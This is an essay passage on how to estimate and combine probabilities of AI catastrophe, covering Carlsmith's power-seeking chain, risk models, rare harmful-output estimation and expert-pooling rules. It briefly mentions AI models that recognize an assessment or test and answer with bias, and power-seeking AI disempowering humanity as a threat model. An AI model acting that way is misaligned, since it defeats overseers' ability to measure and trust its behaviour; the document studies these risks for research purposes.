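Carlsmith knew about these problems and tried the argument with fewer steps. He gave 65 percent for APS systems becoming possible, 35 percent for safe ones being much harder to build, and 20 percent for catastrophe after that, which again comes to about 5 percent. He also restated each step as the chance that it would not happen, but those numbers are just 100 percent minus the originals, so they were bound to give a matching answer. He admitted that neither version was much of a check, because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

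The superforecasters' answers are better evidence that estimating step by step changes the result. Their median for all six steps happening was 1 percent, but multiplying their medians for the individual steps gives only 0.2 percent. Some of the difference may arise because the medians for different steps can come from different people. Even so, the product of Kokotajlo's own estimates for the steps was about a third lower than his overall estimate.

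### Routes outside the chain

A chain estimates the probability of one route to catastrophe and counts every other route as zero. Carlsmith therefore considered his estimate a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than strong incentives, or deploy one by accident. A system that doesn't meet his definition of APS might also seek power. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. The chain also leaves out people using AI to seize power, and catastrophes in which the AI doesn't seek power.

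An estimate may leave out some routes to catastrophe, but listing more of them and adding up their probabilities can make the total too high, even after subtracting any overlap. According to support theory, developed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, people judge an event more likely when someone describes it as a list of specific possibilities. In an experiment the two published in 1994, people put the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58 percent on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73 percent.

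Listing AI disasters could raise estimates more than listing familiar risks such as heart disease, because people know much less about AI disasters. If someone names ten independent routes to catastrophe and a forecaster gives each 1 percent because anything lower feels arrogant, the combined probability is almost 10 percent. Vivid descriptions of the routes may raise the estimate further.

Breaking a catastrophe into steps that must all happen tends to make the estimate too low, while breaking it into alternative routes tends to make it too high. Soares argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If it required five things, each with an 80 percent chance given that the earlier ones went right, humanity would have only a 33 percent chance of surviving. Someone who ignored how the earlier successes made later ones more likely would underestimate that chance and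 so overestimate the risk.

Carlsmith's main reply to his critics is that estimating the conclusion directly has problems too. Forecasters who answer a single question such as "Will AI disempower humanity?" can overlook how many things have to happen first, and some events do need many conditions. This is a good reason to keep estimating step by step, but it doesn't settle which answer to believe when the two methods disagree. At a minimum, forecasters should make both estimates, and try a chain of steps that ends in safety as well as one that ends in disaster.

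Rearranging the steps would not resolve all of Carlsmith's doubts. His scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go," and he thought such visions of the future are usually wrong. He added that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

### Best guesses and averages

Multiplying one best guess for each step gives a single number but doesn't show how uncertain that number is. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his steps, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

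For very small probabilities, this uncertainty can change the answer itself. Suppose a chain gives 1 in 10,000, but the forecaster thinks the right figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. A simple way to describe this is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve. If its median is 1 in 10,000 and its standard deviation is one order of magnitude, then

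mean = median × e^((ln 10)² / 2) ≈ 0.0001 × 14.2 ≈ 0.0014,

or about 1 in 700.

The mean is so much higher because errors in the two directions don't cancel. If the true figure is ten times higher, the risk goes up by 9 in 10,000, while if it is ten times lower, the risk goes down by only 0.9 in 10,000. About 90 percent of the mean comes from the 16 percent of cases in which the risk is above 1 in 1,000. (A lognormal curve includes some impossible probabilities above 100 percent, but capping them only changes the mean to about 1 in 720.)

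The mean is the number to use for a bet. If you think a risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, the mean is about 1 in 200, even though the midpoint on a log scale is 1 in 10,000.

With six steps and independent errors, a modest standard deviation of a factor of 2.6 in each step is enough to produce a spread of one order of magnitude in the final estimate. If the errors are independent, multiplying the mean for each step, instead of the median, gives the right mean for the whole chain. But if someone who is too optimistic about one step is usually too optimistic about the others, the errors add up instead of partly canceling. If they were perfectly correlated, the spread would be almost two and a half orders of magnitude. Carlsmith also tried drawing the probability of each step at random from a range, and noted that this missed some of the correlations.

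### Conditional trees

Most of Carlsmith's steps may not be settled for decades. A conditional tree instead looks for events in the next few years that would change a forecaster's estimate of the final outcome. The forecaster gives the chance of an early event E, then the chance of catastrophe X if E happens and if it doesn't. The two branches have to average out to the forecaster's current estimate:

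P(X) = P(E) × P(X given E) + P(not E) × P(X given not E).

The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project gave a 1 percent chance to an evaluator's finding that would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent. For their overall estimate to be 0.1 percent, their estimate without the finding must be about 0.091 percent. The absence of the finding, which they considered 99 percent likely, would therefore lower their estimate by less than a tenth. The most useful questions are about events that would change people's minds a lot and have a reasonable chance of happening.

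In 2024 the institute published a case study that used conditional trees to find such questions about AI. Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters about what would change their minds, and wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which the researchers used to calculate how much they could expect to learn from each answer about extinction from AI by 2100. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

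Eight forecasters is a small group, and the calculation depends on how far they expected to change their minds. Still, the method seems useful for choosing what to monitor, even for someone who doesn't trust the final probability.

### Risk models for AI

Carlsmith worked mostly alone and chose his numbers by judgment. Since 2025, several groups have tried to build something closer to the probabilistic risk assessments used for nuclear reactors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed it.

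PRA normally assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. This is much harder for a general-purpose AI system, because people can use it for almost anything. In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed an adaptation of PRA in which assessors systematically examine the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from these features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. Assessors then report bands of risk instead of a single probability, and record the assumptions behind them.

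Malcolm Murray and colleagues published a method the same year that does produce numbers. Its models multiply how often people attempt an attack, how likely they are to complete every stage, and how much harm a successful attack does. The researchers estimate the harm without AI from historical data, then ask experts how an AI system with a given score on a test of hacking skill would change each quantity. They turn the experts' answers into probability distributions and draw from them repeatedly, which preserves the uncertainty that multiplying best guesses would hide. A companion study applied the method to several kinds of cyberattack and found that AI generally increased the risk, in some cases by making attacks more likely to succeed and in others by letting people attack more often or with less skill.

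For biological misuse, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in 2025. Their median estimate was a 0.3 percent chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. But 100,000 deaths is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, so a model would need further steps to estimate the chance of one.

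Most current models also treat their quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modeling such connections takes a lot of work, because five quantities have 10 possible pairs and ten quantities have 45. Jackson's team has tried using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how each variable depends on others, to decide when the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks is too high. These networks can represent the connections, but someone still has to estimate how strong each one is. The standard version also can't include feedback, such as defenders responding to attackers.

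The workshop's participants thought many of these models give only lower bounds, because each covers a few scenarios out of a very large number. That makes the models more useful for comparing safety measures than for showing that a system is safe enough. Two models might give different estimates of the expected damage but still show that the same measure would reduce it most. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reached a similar conclusion about reactors in 1979.

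Reactor analysts could eventually compare their predictions with thousands of reactor-years of experience. Nobody can do the same for AI catastrophe, so Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. In one kind of trial, novices attempt a hacking task with an AI system's help, and researchers compare the novices' improvement with the experts' predictions. This would test one step in the model, but not whether the model includes the right steps.

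### Too few experts

These models need estimates from people who know both the field under threat, such as cybersecurity, and what AI can do in it. The workshop's participants said such people are scarce. Superforecasters might replace some of them, but it is unclear whether they can judge highly technical questions, such as how much a particular AI skill would help at one stage of an attack.

Some researchers have therefore asked language models to play the part of experts. This is cheap, and in some studies the models' estimates correlated closely with people's. However, a high correlation shows only that the models and people rank risks in a similar order. If all of a model's estimates were a thousand times too low, the correlation on a log scale would be the same. Language models also tend to do better on subjects that are common in their training data, and that data may contain little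 reliable material on AI catastrophe scenarios.

Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since AI systems would be helping to judge how dangerous AI systems are. A capable model might recognize what the assessment is for and give biased answers. They don't think this rules out using language models, but they want researchers to validate the results and keep people involved.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried a Delphi study in which all the experts were language models. They wanted to assign probabilities to the claims in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Other people can repeat this procedure more easily than one that uses a panel of human experts, but getting the same answer again doesn't show that it is right.

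Their results also show how quickly doubts add up. They examined a small part of an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, a reader would need to be about 99.3 percent confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. To reduce the total doubt to one in a million, the doubt about each component could be no more than about one in seven million, which is far lower than any error rate Ord and colleagues collected from science and medicine.

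A system may be safe even if its safety case is flawed. Barrett and colleagues point out that their calculation assumes the components are independent and all necessary. Several diverse arguments for the same claim could give more confidence in it.

### Estimating rare outputs

One part of the chain, how often a model gives a harmful answer, is easier to measure. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several small models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using the most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of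 them.

Waiting for a one-in-a-billion output would take too long, so researchers estimate its rate from more common outputs. One method starts by measuring how likely each of several hundred requests is to produce the unwanted behavior. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest ones tend to rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so researchers can extend the trend to a much larger set of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000. For misuse, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk.

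Another method, importance sampling, uses an altered model that produces the rare output more often. If the alteration makes a particular output 10,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence in the original model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this method to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion, and checked them against independent estimates. On the smaller of the two test models, for events rarer than one in 10 million, 95 percent of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the independent estimate. That is impressive for such rare events, although both models were far smaller than today's leading systems.

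These methods can check very small probabilities against data, which forecasters of AI catastrophe can't do. But they measure how often a model produces a certain output under certain conditions, and Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording of a request can change that rate by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues assumed that their test requests resembled those the model would receive in use, and they noted that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their requests to it. Tests could also be misleading if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

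Even if the rate of dangerous answers were measured perfectly, most of the steps from an answer to a catastrophe would still have to be estimated. Suppose a model answers a billion requests a day, and one answer in a billion is dangerous. The model would then give about 365 dangerous answers a year. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a catastrophe, independently of the others, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 2,700. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 2.7 million. Which chance is more realistic depends on what people do with the answers, whether anyone stops them and how much damage they could cause. Sampling the model's outputs cannot measure any of these.

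## How should widely differing estimates be combined?

Organizers who collect many probabilities often want to combine them into one, which statisticians call pooling. If the estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, the choice of formula can greatly change the result. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, 1 percent, 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and one in a million.

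The arithmetic mean is the sum of the five probabilities divided by five. The median is the middle estimate. The geometric mean of odds is the fifth root of the product of the five odds, which is then converted back to a probability. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives the same result. The table also shows the results if the expert with the lowest estimate gives a different one.

| Method | Lowest answer: 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | Zero |
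|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.065% | 0.004% | Zero |

The highest estimate largely determines the arithmetic mean. If the other four experts all said zero, the mean would still be 2 percent. The median depends only on the middle estimate, provided no other estimate crosses it. The median would stay at 0.1 percent even if the top two experts both said 90 percent.

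In the log-odds average, a tenfold change in any expert's odds changes the result by a factor of about 1.6, and an expert's estimate can be arbitrarily low. If one expert moves from one in a million to one in a trillion, their odds fall by six factors of ten and the result becomes about 16 times smaller, even though nobody has shown that people can tell these two probabilities apart.

A single estimate of zero brings the log-odds average to zero, however many other experts there are. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, exclude zeros from this kind of pooling. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines forecasts from AI models, sets the combined forecast to zero under every rule if any model forecasts zero, or to 50 percent if another model forecasts 100 percent. For a catastrophe, that convention would let one careless respondent reduce the combined estimate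 to zero.

Organizers could instead replace each zero with a very small number, but the average would depend on the number they chose. For the XPT's forecasts of extinction from AI, with 7 zeros among 163 answers, choosing one in a trillion instead of one in a million would lower the log-odds average by a factor of 1.8. With one zero among five experts, the same choice would lower it by a factor of 16.

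### When one expert is right

The arithmetic mean makes sense if you think one of the experts is right but don't know which. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the conditions under which various rules produce the correct probability, and averaging does so when an unknown fact determines which estimate applies. If each of the five experts has a one in five chance of having the right model, the chance of catastrophe is a fifth of 10 percent, plus a fifth of 1 percent, and so on, for a total of 2.2 percent.

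The arithmetic mean also keeps totals consistent. Suppose two experts both put the chance of catastrophe this century at 10.1 percent. One gives 10 percent to the years before 2050 and 0.1 percent to the years after, and the other gives the reverse. The arithmetic mean is 5.05 percent for each period, which adds up to 10.1 percent. The log-odds average is about 1 percent for each period, or about 2 percent in total, even though both experts put the total at 10.1 percent.

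*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online post, makes this objection with a similar example. You could rescale the pooled numbers to make them add up, but the answer to one question would then depend on which other questions the organizer asked.

A commenter on the post described a case where the arithmetic mean fails badly. Nine people say a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and the tenth person says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain.

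Another reader replied with a case that has the same numbers. Ten people estimate the chance that, within a year, you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine look at the length of the sequence and conclude that a match would be a 1 in 100 million coincidence. The tenth looks up the sequence in a database, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. Here only the outlier's estimate is worth using, but no formula that uses only the ten numbers can distinguish this case from the lottery.

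### Averaging the evidence

The main argument for averaging log-odds is that an expert's log-odds equal a starting point plus the strength of the evidence the expert has seen. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains that averaging the panel's log-odds therefore gives the belief of an imaginary expert whose evidence is as strong as the panel's average.

This method, also known as logarithmic pooling, has a property called external Bayesianity. If the experts all learn a new fact and agree on how much more likely it is if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't, they get the same answer whether they update their estimates before or after pooling them. The table shows what happens to the five experts' estimates if the fact is ten times as likely when a catastrophe is coming.

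| Method | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.6% | 18.5% |
| Log-odds average | 0.64% | 0.64% |

Dietrich and List point out that without this property, someone could influence the panel's answer by choosing when to release information. But the property concerns only information that every expert receives. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) notes that it does not apply when the combined sources rest on different data.

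The arithmetic mean's failure is also less serious than it looks. If one expert is right and nobody knows which, the new fact is evidence about who it is. A fact that is more likely before a catastrophe favors the expert who said 10 percent. If the panel follows Bayes' rule and gives that expert more weight after the update, the 12.6 percent becomes 18.5 percent and the two orders agree.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula for pooling experts' opinions can be externally Bayesian and also keep totals consistent. Adopting one expert's opinion does both, but it ignores the other experts. The paper also cites statisticians who doubt that a panel's combined opinion has to behave like one person's beliefs.

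Some people favor averaging log-odds because they think an expert who says one in a million must have strong evidence, which the arithmetic mean ignores. But a tiny probability can also reflect a lack of evidence. The post against log-odds gives the example of two experts predicting 20 coin flips. One gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence a 10 percent chance. Only the second expert claims to know something surprising about the coin.

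Some people think a tiny probability is the natural starting point for any unprecedented disaster, including AI catastrophe, while others think it would take strong evidence of safety to justify such a low estimate for AI.

### Adding up the evidence

If experts have different evidence, the group knows more than any one member, so any average of their estimates can be wrong. Suppose two experts start at 50 percent, and each finds independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25 percent. The combined evidence should lower the estimate to 10 percent. If they had instead started at 10 percent and each moved up to 25 percent, the combined estimate should be 50 percent.

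For *n* experts with independent evidence and a shared starting point, or prior,

combined odds = product of the experts' odds / (prior odds)^(*n* − 1).

For the five experts, this formula gives about 1 in 9 quadrillion if the prior was 50 percent, 1 in 93 million if it was 1 percent, and 1 in 8,900 if it was 0.1 percent. It is therefore useless unless the experts agree on a prior. They would also need separate evidence, but people who study AI risk have mostly read the same arguments.

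Extremizing is a compromise between averaging the evidence and adding it up. The organizer averages the forecasters' log-odds, then multiplies the result by a number greater than one, which moves the probability away from 50 percent. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that this can correct two distortions. The first is the end-of-scale effect, which pushes the arithmetic mean toward 50 percent, but not the median and arguably not the log-odds average. The second affects all three methods. Forecasters are cautious because their own information is limited, and they don't allow for what the rest of the group knows.

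*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) applies extremizing to AI forecasts. It cites Tetlock's finding that extremizing improved accuracy in a forecasting tournament, where a diverse group's 30 percent might become 15 or 10 percent. It suggests that the same adjustment could lower a forecast about AI from around 20 percent to 10 or 7 percent.

Doubling the log-odds changes very small probabilities far more. It lowers 30 percent to about 15 percent, but it lowers the five experts' 0.065 percent to 1 in 2.4 million, about 1,500 times smaller. A multiplier that works well for mid-range probabilities could be badly wrong for very small ones.

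The adjustment could also go in the wrong direction. Peker and Wilkening argue that forecasts should move away from the group's shared prior, which need not be 50 percent. Suppose the five experts all started at 1 in 10,000. Their log-odds average of 0.065 percent then means that their evidence, on balance, raised their estimates of the risk. Doubling the average's log-odds distance from that prior gives about 0.4 percent, roughly 10,000 times the result of doubling its distance from 50 percent.

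Peker and Wilkening estimate the prior by asking people for their own forecast and for a prediction of the group's average forecast. They report better calibration on 910 tasks, but the tasks covered topics such as scientific statements, state capitals and artwork prices, not rare disasters.

Extremizing also counts shared information more than once. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) explains that logarithmic pooling is externally Bayesian only if the experts' weights add up to one. Doubling the log-odds makes the weights add up to two, so if every expert learns a fact that multiplies their odds by ten, the pooled odds rise a hundredfold. This is a serious problem when the experts follow the same news about AI.

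### Which rule has forecast best?

In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling methods on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters. The log-odds average had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean or the median, and extremizing improved it further. In 1978, David Seaver had found little difference between the log-odds average and the arithmetic mean when 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions. But Seaver's probabilities ran from 5 to 95 percent, a range where the two methods usually give similar answers.

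The log-odds average again did best of the three on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with recent forecasts given more weight. Its average log loss was 0.370, compared with 0.380 for the median and 0.392 for the arithmetic mean (lower is better). Multiplying the log-odds by 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score but raised the log loss to 0.386. Without the weighting, the log-odds average scored 0.409, so the weighting mattered more than the choice between these methods. The forecasts ranged from 1 to 99 percent.

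*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that averaging AI forecasters' log-odds did not consistently beat averaging their probabilities. It also notes that the arithmetic mean of the probabilities always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average, under both the Brier and log scores. Averaging log-odds has no such guarantee under the Brier score.

Some tests can't distinguish between the rules. Tammet and colleagues give the example of two forecasts, 30 and 80 percent. The arithmetic mean is 55 percent, the log-odds average is 57 percent, and multiplying the odds gives 63 percent. If a test only counts how often the combined forecast is on the correct side of 50 percent, all three score the same.

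None of these comparisons shows which rule is best below 1 percent, so the choice has to depend on why the experts disagree. If they have shared their evidence and still differ by factors of thousands, they probably disagree about which model of the world is right. In that case, the arithmetic mean seems best, as long as the organizers check that the highest estimates are serious. The median describes the typical respondent well, but it doesn't reflect how high the estimates above it are.

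### Weighting experts by a test

All the methods described so far can give some experts more weight than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way to set the weights by testing the experts. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantities of interest and for test questions from their own field, whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. A typical panel has 11 experts and 14 test questions, according to *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025).

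The test scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Experts are statistically accurate if about 5 percent of the true values fall below their 5th percentiles, 45 percent fall between their 5th and 50th, and so on. They are informative if their ranges are narrow. The organizers then average the experts' whole probability distributions, weighting each expert by both scores.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They weighted experts by their performance on about 80 percent of each study's questions and tested the weights on the rest. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the studies. They also shuffled experts' answers between panel members and found that chance could not explain how much the experts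 differed in skill.

Averaging experts' distributions also beat averaging their best guesses. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200, with or without performance weights.

Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, goes further, arguing that analysts should not combine experts' point estimates at all, because experts' errors are so fat-tailed that adding more experts can make the average worse. This warning applies directly to quantities in AI risk models, such as the number of cyberattacks a year. It matters less for the probability of a single event, which can't exceed 100 percent, because that cap limits how far one expert can raise the arithmetic mean.

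To use Cooke's method for AI catastrophe, organizers would need test questions. They could ask how a new model will score on a test, or how many AI incidents a database will record next year. But with 14 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should expect one or two true values to fall outside their 90 percent ranges. So few questions can't show whether the expert can tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

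Skill at these questions might not carry over to forecasting catastrophe either, and the XPT has found no sign so far that it does. Choosing the wrong test is very risky because the method sometimes gives all the weight to the best scorer. With the five experts, the final answer could be 10 percent or one in a million, depending on who scored best on questions about AI progress.

### Representing the range of informed views

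The US nuclear regulator faced a similar disagreement over earthquakes, where two sets of expert estimates led to a 25-fold difference in the calculated risk at one plant. The regulator, the Department of Energy and the electricity industry's research institute sponsored a procedure for such cases, which the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), led by Robert Budnitz, published in 1997. The committee thought many of the problems with earlier studies came from how they were run, not from the science.

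In a SSHAC study, some specialists present data and others argue for a particular model. Evaluators must then weigh all the models, including ones they reject, and produce a distribution that represents the range of views informed specialists would hold if they had all taken part. A separate panel reviews the process throughout. The most thorough studies involve several workshops and can take years.

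SSHAC differs from Cooke's method, which tries to find the experts who are most often right. It doesn't need test questions, which is an advantage for AI. But it needs agreement on who counts as an informed specialist, and the resulting estimate for AI would change a lot depending on whether the organizers included machine learning researchers, people who work on AI safety, economists or superforecasters. Earthquake specialists also have records of past earthquakes and established models to evaluate, whereas models of AI catastrophe are new and leave out many scenarios.

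Even so, asking people to represent views they reject could be useful. An evaluator who thinks the risk is one in a million would have to describe the beliefs of a well-informed person who puts it at 10 percent, and say how much weight those beliefs deserve.

### Delphi rounds

Saeri and colleagues say that the anonymous rounds of a Delphi study reduce the pressure to conform or defer to high-status members. The rounds also remove disagreements that come only from reading a definition differently, which is useful when "catastrophe" can mean a million deaths or 800 million.

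Several projects on AI risk use a version of the Delphi method called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate." Experts answer alone, discuss the results, and answer again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says the experts don't have to agree or even change their first estimates. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts looked at the hardest hacking task an imagined AI model could solve, then estimated the chance that criminals using the model would succeed in developing and deploying malware. The organizers combined the estimates with a formula, so a Delphi study may still need a pooling rule.

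*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked nine experts to estimate each quantity at several levels of AI ability. Each estimate consisted of four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the extremes. To reduce the work, the organizers skipped steps that already had at least an 85 percent chance of success without AI.

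*Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models in place of both the expert panel and the mediator who summarizes its discussion. Each simulated expert has a different background, meant to match the variety of a human panel, but their agreement would still be weak evidence if they shared the same mistakes.

Agreement among humans can be misleading as well. Cooke reviewed 40 panels and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed. When probabilities are very small, the feedback experts receive could also influence the outcome. The five experts' mean is 2.2 percent and their median is 0.1 percent, and they might move toward whichever number the organizer shows them as the group's view.

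A Delphi study of AI catastrophe should show participants the full range of answers and the reasons for the highest and lowest. It probably wouldn't produce a consensus, since months of argument in the XPT and the 2023 project on AI risk changed few minds. But it could show which disagreements remain after everyone understands the question.

### Who is on the panel?

No pooling rule can correct for a panel that leaves out part of the range of opinion. For example, adding two people from the same end of the range to a panel of five experts can shift the combined estimate toward that end.

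| Method | Two more say 10% | Two more say one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Median | 1% | 0.01% |
| Log-odds average | 0.28% | 0.01% |

Here the median changes a hundredfold depending on whom the organizers invite, while the arithmetic mean changes by less than a factor of three. The median is robust to a few extreme answers, but not to a change in the balance of the panel.

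The same thing can happen in a large study. Suppose everyone in the XPT had given their group's median for extinction from AI by 2100, which was 0.38 percent for the 88 superforecasters and 3 percent for the 29 AI experts. The log-odds average would be 0.6 percent. If the two groups had swapped sizes but kept the same estimates, it would be 1.8 percent.

Respondents also select themselves. Those who choose to work on AI risk were often worried about it beforehand, while those who think the idea is silly may ignore the invitation, drop out or refuse to give a number. Recruiting more people in the same way makes the average more precise without making it more representative. Organizers can at least report how they chose people, how many declined and how the answers differ between groups.

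### Two camps

When a panel splits into two camps, a pooled estimate may match nobody's view. At the end of the 2023 project, the median skeptic said 0.12 percent and the median concerned participant said 20 percent. The arithmetic mean of these two figures is about 10 percent, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.7 percent. With 11 people in each camp and no overlap between their estimates, the median of all 22 would fall between the two camps. Adding one more skeptic would move it to the highest estimate among the skeptics.

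Dietrich and List distinguish between a consensus, which members adopt as their own belief, and a compromise, which they use only when acting as a group. A committee that has to agree on one number can reasonably use a compromise. But if it publishes only that number, readers may mistake it for a consensus and won't see that the disagreement is about a few specific questions that further research might answer.

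For AI catastrophe, it is better to publish each camp's estimates and reasons separately and let readers choose the weights. A reader who gives the concerned camp a 10 percent chance of being right and the skeptics 90 percent should put the risk at about 2 percent. To get below 1 percent, they would have to give the concerned camp less than about a 4.4 percent chance.

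## Should the answer be a single probability?

Publishing each camp's estimate separately assumes that the estimates are worth publishing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on them. They think a government that restricts what people can do owes those people an explanation, and don't think anyone can explain a particular probability of extinction from AI well enough to persuade a skeptic. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts privately.

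Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of records might change the answer by 20 percent. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

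A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from how frequency falls with size. Nobody has a model that reliable for the technology and politics on which the risk from AI depends.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, and few participants drew on quantitative models in their written reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on other questions is enough reason to trust such a forecast. They would not, for example, believe an accurate election forecaster who said that aliens were about to land.

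Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that you can't tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is just as good except for never giving a probability below 1 percent. The two forecasters answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the perfect forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million questions to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better log score, and on the order of a trillion to have the same chance with the Brier score.

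These figures would be lower if both people answered the same questions, because most of the luck would cancel out. The log score would then need something like 100,000 questions. If every question had a true probability below 1 percent, it would need a thousand or two, which is still far more than anyone has on events resembling an AI catastrophe.

### What a stated number is good for

Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus at the time, replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that everyone who discusses AI policy already makes claims about the future, and that numbers make those claims clearer than words like "negligible" do.

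In her example, you put the risk from AI at one in a million and she puts it at 10 percent. If an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, you would raise your estimate to 1 in 1,000 and she would raise hers to 10.2 percent. You think such an attack has a 1 percent chance, while she thinks it has an 80 percent chance. So the two of you disagree about the next few years as well as about the final outcome, and events can show which of you was closer.

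Hickman's example contains a mistake that helps her case. She calls your change from one in a million to 1 in 1,000 tenfold, but it is a thousandfold. By itself, a 1 percent chance of moving to 1 in 1,000 makes your overall estimate at least 1 in 100,000, so you can't consistently say one in a million. Nobody could have caught this if you had only called the risk negligible.

A government that refuses to state a probability may still be acting on one. Suppose a safety rule would halve the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, but would also cause 1,000 deaths by delaying new medicines. If the government counts all lives equally and rejects the rule because of those 1,000 deaths, it is treating the catastrophe as less likely than 1 in 400,000. Narayanan and Kapoor make unstated estimates too. They say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and that governments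 should choose policies compatible with a range of estimates. Hickman asks how much the risk would increase, and what the range is.

But she does not answer their main objection. As evidence that forecasts are useful, she cites Metaculus users, who put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and at 70 percent by February 11, 2022, two weeks before it happened. This is impressive, but the event was a few weeks away and there was plenty of news to follow, so it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 1 percent risk of extinction from a risk of one in a million.

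Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a number alone can't justify a costly restriction, but their argument doesn't show that the risk is small. They put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, which is a principle about how governments should behave, not evidence about AI. They also want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high, which seems a fair question.

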